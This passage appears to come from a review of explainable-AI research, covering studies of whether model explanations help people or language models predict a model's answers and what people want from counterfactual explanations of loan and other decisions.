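The explanations led to about 15 more correct predictions in 700, a gain about as small as the one Yin and Neubig measured with contrastive explanations. Yet mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

Higher confidence is a danger because people use their confidence to decide when to check their predictions. Suppose someone runs the model on the changed question whenever their confidence is below 4, and otherwise acts on their own prediction. The average participant would have checked before reading the explanations but not afterwards, although more than a third of their predictions were still wrong. The explanations could therefore leave people worse off, even though they made the predictions slightly more accurate.

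Part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing each question a second time. Hong and Roth don't report a group that answered twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the rise this explains.

Participants also wrote their reasons, which suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this condition to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches. Explanations helped less when the follow-up question changed a condition they had not addressed. Some were misleading. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

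The gains were much larger when language models made the predictions instead of people. Averaged over the types of question and the models being explained, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the predictors answering more often when given explanations, since they could also decline to guess. On the questions that people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. That is not much better than chance for a yes-or-no question, so the larger gains are weak evidence of what people would learn from the explanations.

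### Language models in place of readers

Most of the larger tests use a language model as the reader, since it can make thousands of predictions at low cost. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five language models to predict the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, were in both groups. The inputs described real cases from seven datasets, such as patients who may have heart disease. Each changed input was another case that differed from the original in at most two features.

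The models' explanations of their own answers raised a predictor model's accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. So models that often fail to edit an input to change their own answer can still write explanations that help another model predict them. Some models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so their answers can't be predicted perfectly. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a normalised gain of 36 per cent, but even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78 per cent.

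To find out whether the gain depends on self-knowledge, the experimenters replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. The drop was consistent, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models can't infer. But about nine tenths of the gain remained, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model could have given for that answer.

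Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The average normalised gain was lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest on diabetes, at 43 per cent.

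Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such explanations with attributions put into words. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short encyclopedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions the passage can't answer. For the attributions, a method found the sentence or word that most influenced each answer, and a fixed template turned it into an explanation such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentence", followed by the sentence. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

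| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's reasons, given after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The models' step-by-step reasoning helped predictors most. Attributed sentences helped less, but far more than the reasons models gave after answering, and single words did not help. In one case, a model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer when asked for the Eastern office's founding date.

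Much of the reasoning's benefit came from what it revealed about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24 points, and its accuracy at predicting the other two models by 18 points on average.

Hong and Roth infer from the rewritten attributions that information matters more than fluency. However, GPT-4o mini received the same evidence as the templates and only had to phrase it as one concise sentence. Either its rewriting lost information, or the exact wording strongly affects this predictor. Their other test, which trained a small model on the explanations, did not reproduce the advantage of attributed sentences, and only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped.

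### How a language model can pass without the explanation

A predictor that can already do the task may not use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that text classifiers assigned, using test sets in which exactly half of those labels were wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, a predictor given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier, scored above 70 per cent. It must have made at least two fifths of the classifier's errors too.

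Adding explanations changed few predictions. For three of the four predictors, the gains were small, whether the explanations were attributions, written reasons or lists of concepts. The fourth showed the reverse pattern. The content of an explanation often made no difference. When the classifier distinguished between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another used words like "scholarship" and "professor". Predictors scored 71.2 per cent with each method.

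One remedy is to replace the names of the classes with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor can't solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an empty explanation that associates Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It reveals which class the label stands for but nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing predictors on more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the predictor can't already solve. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

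### What people want from a counterfactual

Methods that search for counterfactuals usually minimise the size of the change or the number of features changed. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer such changes. They showed 20 people pairs of changes that would each turn a refused loan into an approved one. Participants chose the smaller change in about 63 per cent of cases and the one affecting fewer features in about 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

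The reasons they gave varied. Some would rather change jobs than borrow less, and others would rather do the opposite. Choudhury and colleagues therefore gave each person their own weight wᵢ for the difficulty of changing feature i:

personal distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ.

Suppose one option raises income by 10 per cent of its range, and another cuts the loan by 15 per cent of its range. The first is the smaller change. But for someone who finds income three times as hard to change as the loan, the weighted distances are 0.30 and 0.15, so the second option is better.

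In a second study, 41 people each attended two interviews. In the first, they chose between two changes in each of 25 scenarios, and a statistical model estimated their weights from these choices. In the second, they picked the option with the smaller personal distance over the one with the smaller ordinary distance 80.2 per cent of the time. The interviewers also made a preferred change gradually larger until the participant rejected it, and found that most people had limits, such as a credit score above 780 or a rise in income of more than 20 per cent. Participants showed no preference for round numbers, choosing them in 50.6 per cent of cases.

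From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a model that discards any option beyond a person's limits and then chooses the remaining option with the smallest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but those choices came from the same study they had used to build the model. The loan decisions came from a decision tree, and participants only imagined making the changes.

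Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, also found that people care whether a suggested change is achievable. They used ratings from 206 people of 30 counterfactuals, such as one telling a woman who works 20 hours a week that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn above average. People rated each counterfactual on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility and trust, meaning belief that the change would bring about the outcome. An extra point on either six-point scale went with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Together, the seven qualities accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Some of this may be a halo effect, because the same people gave all the ratings, and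 someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything.

Measures that a computer can calculate would let developers avoid user studies, but they do much worse. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven common measures. Across all 85, six of the measures had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with ratings of overall quality. The exception, at 0.31, was the "trust score", which measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real examples of its new class than to those of other classes. Combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

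The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so lower numbers mean more approval. Liedeker and colleagues treat higher numbers as approval and conclude, for example, that people preferred counterfactuals that changed a mushroom only slightly. That conclusion is right only if they reversed the scale first, which they don't mention doing. Otherwise, people preferred larger changes. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations within each dataset.

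None of these three studies asked participants to predict a model's output, and a counterfactual that people like may not help them do so. Domnich and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that measured both prediction and trust. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. Wang and Yin found that counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust in the model.
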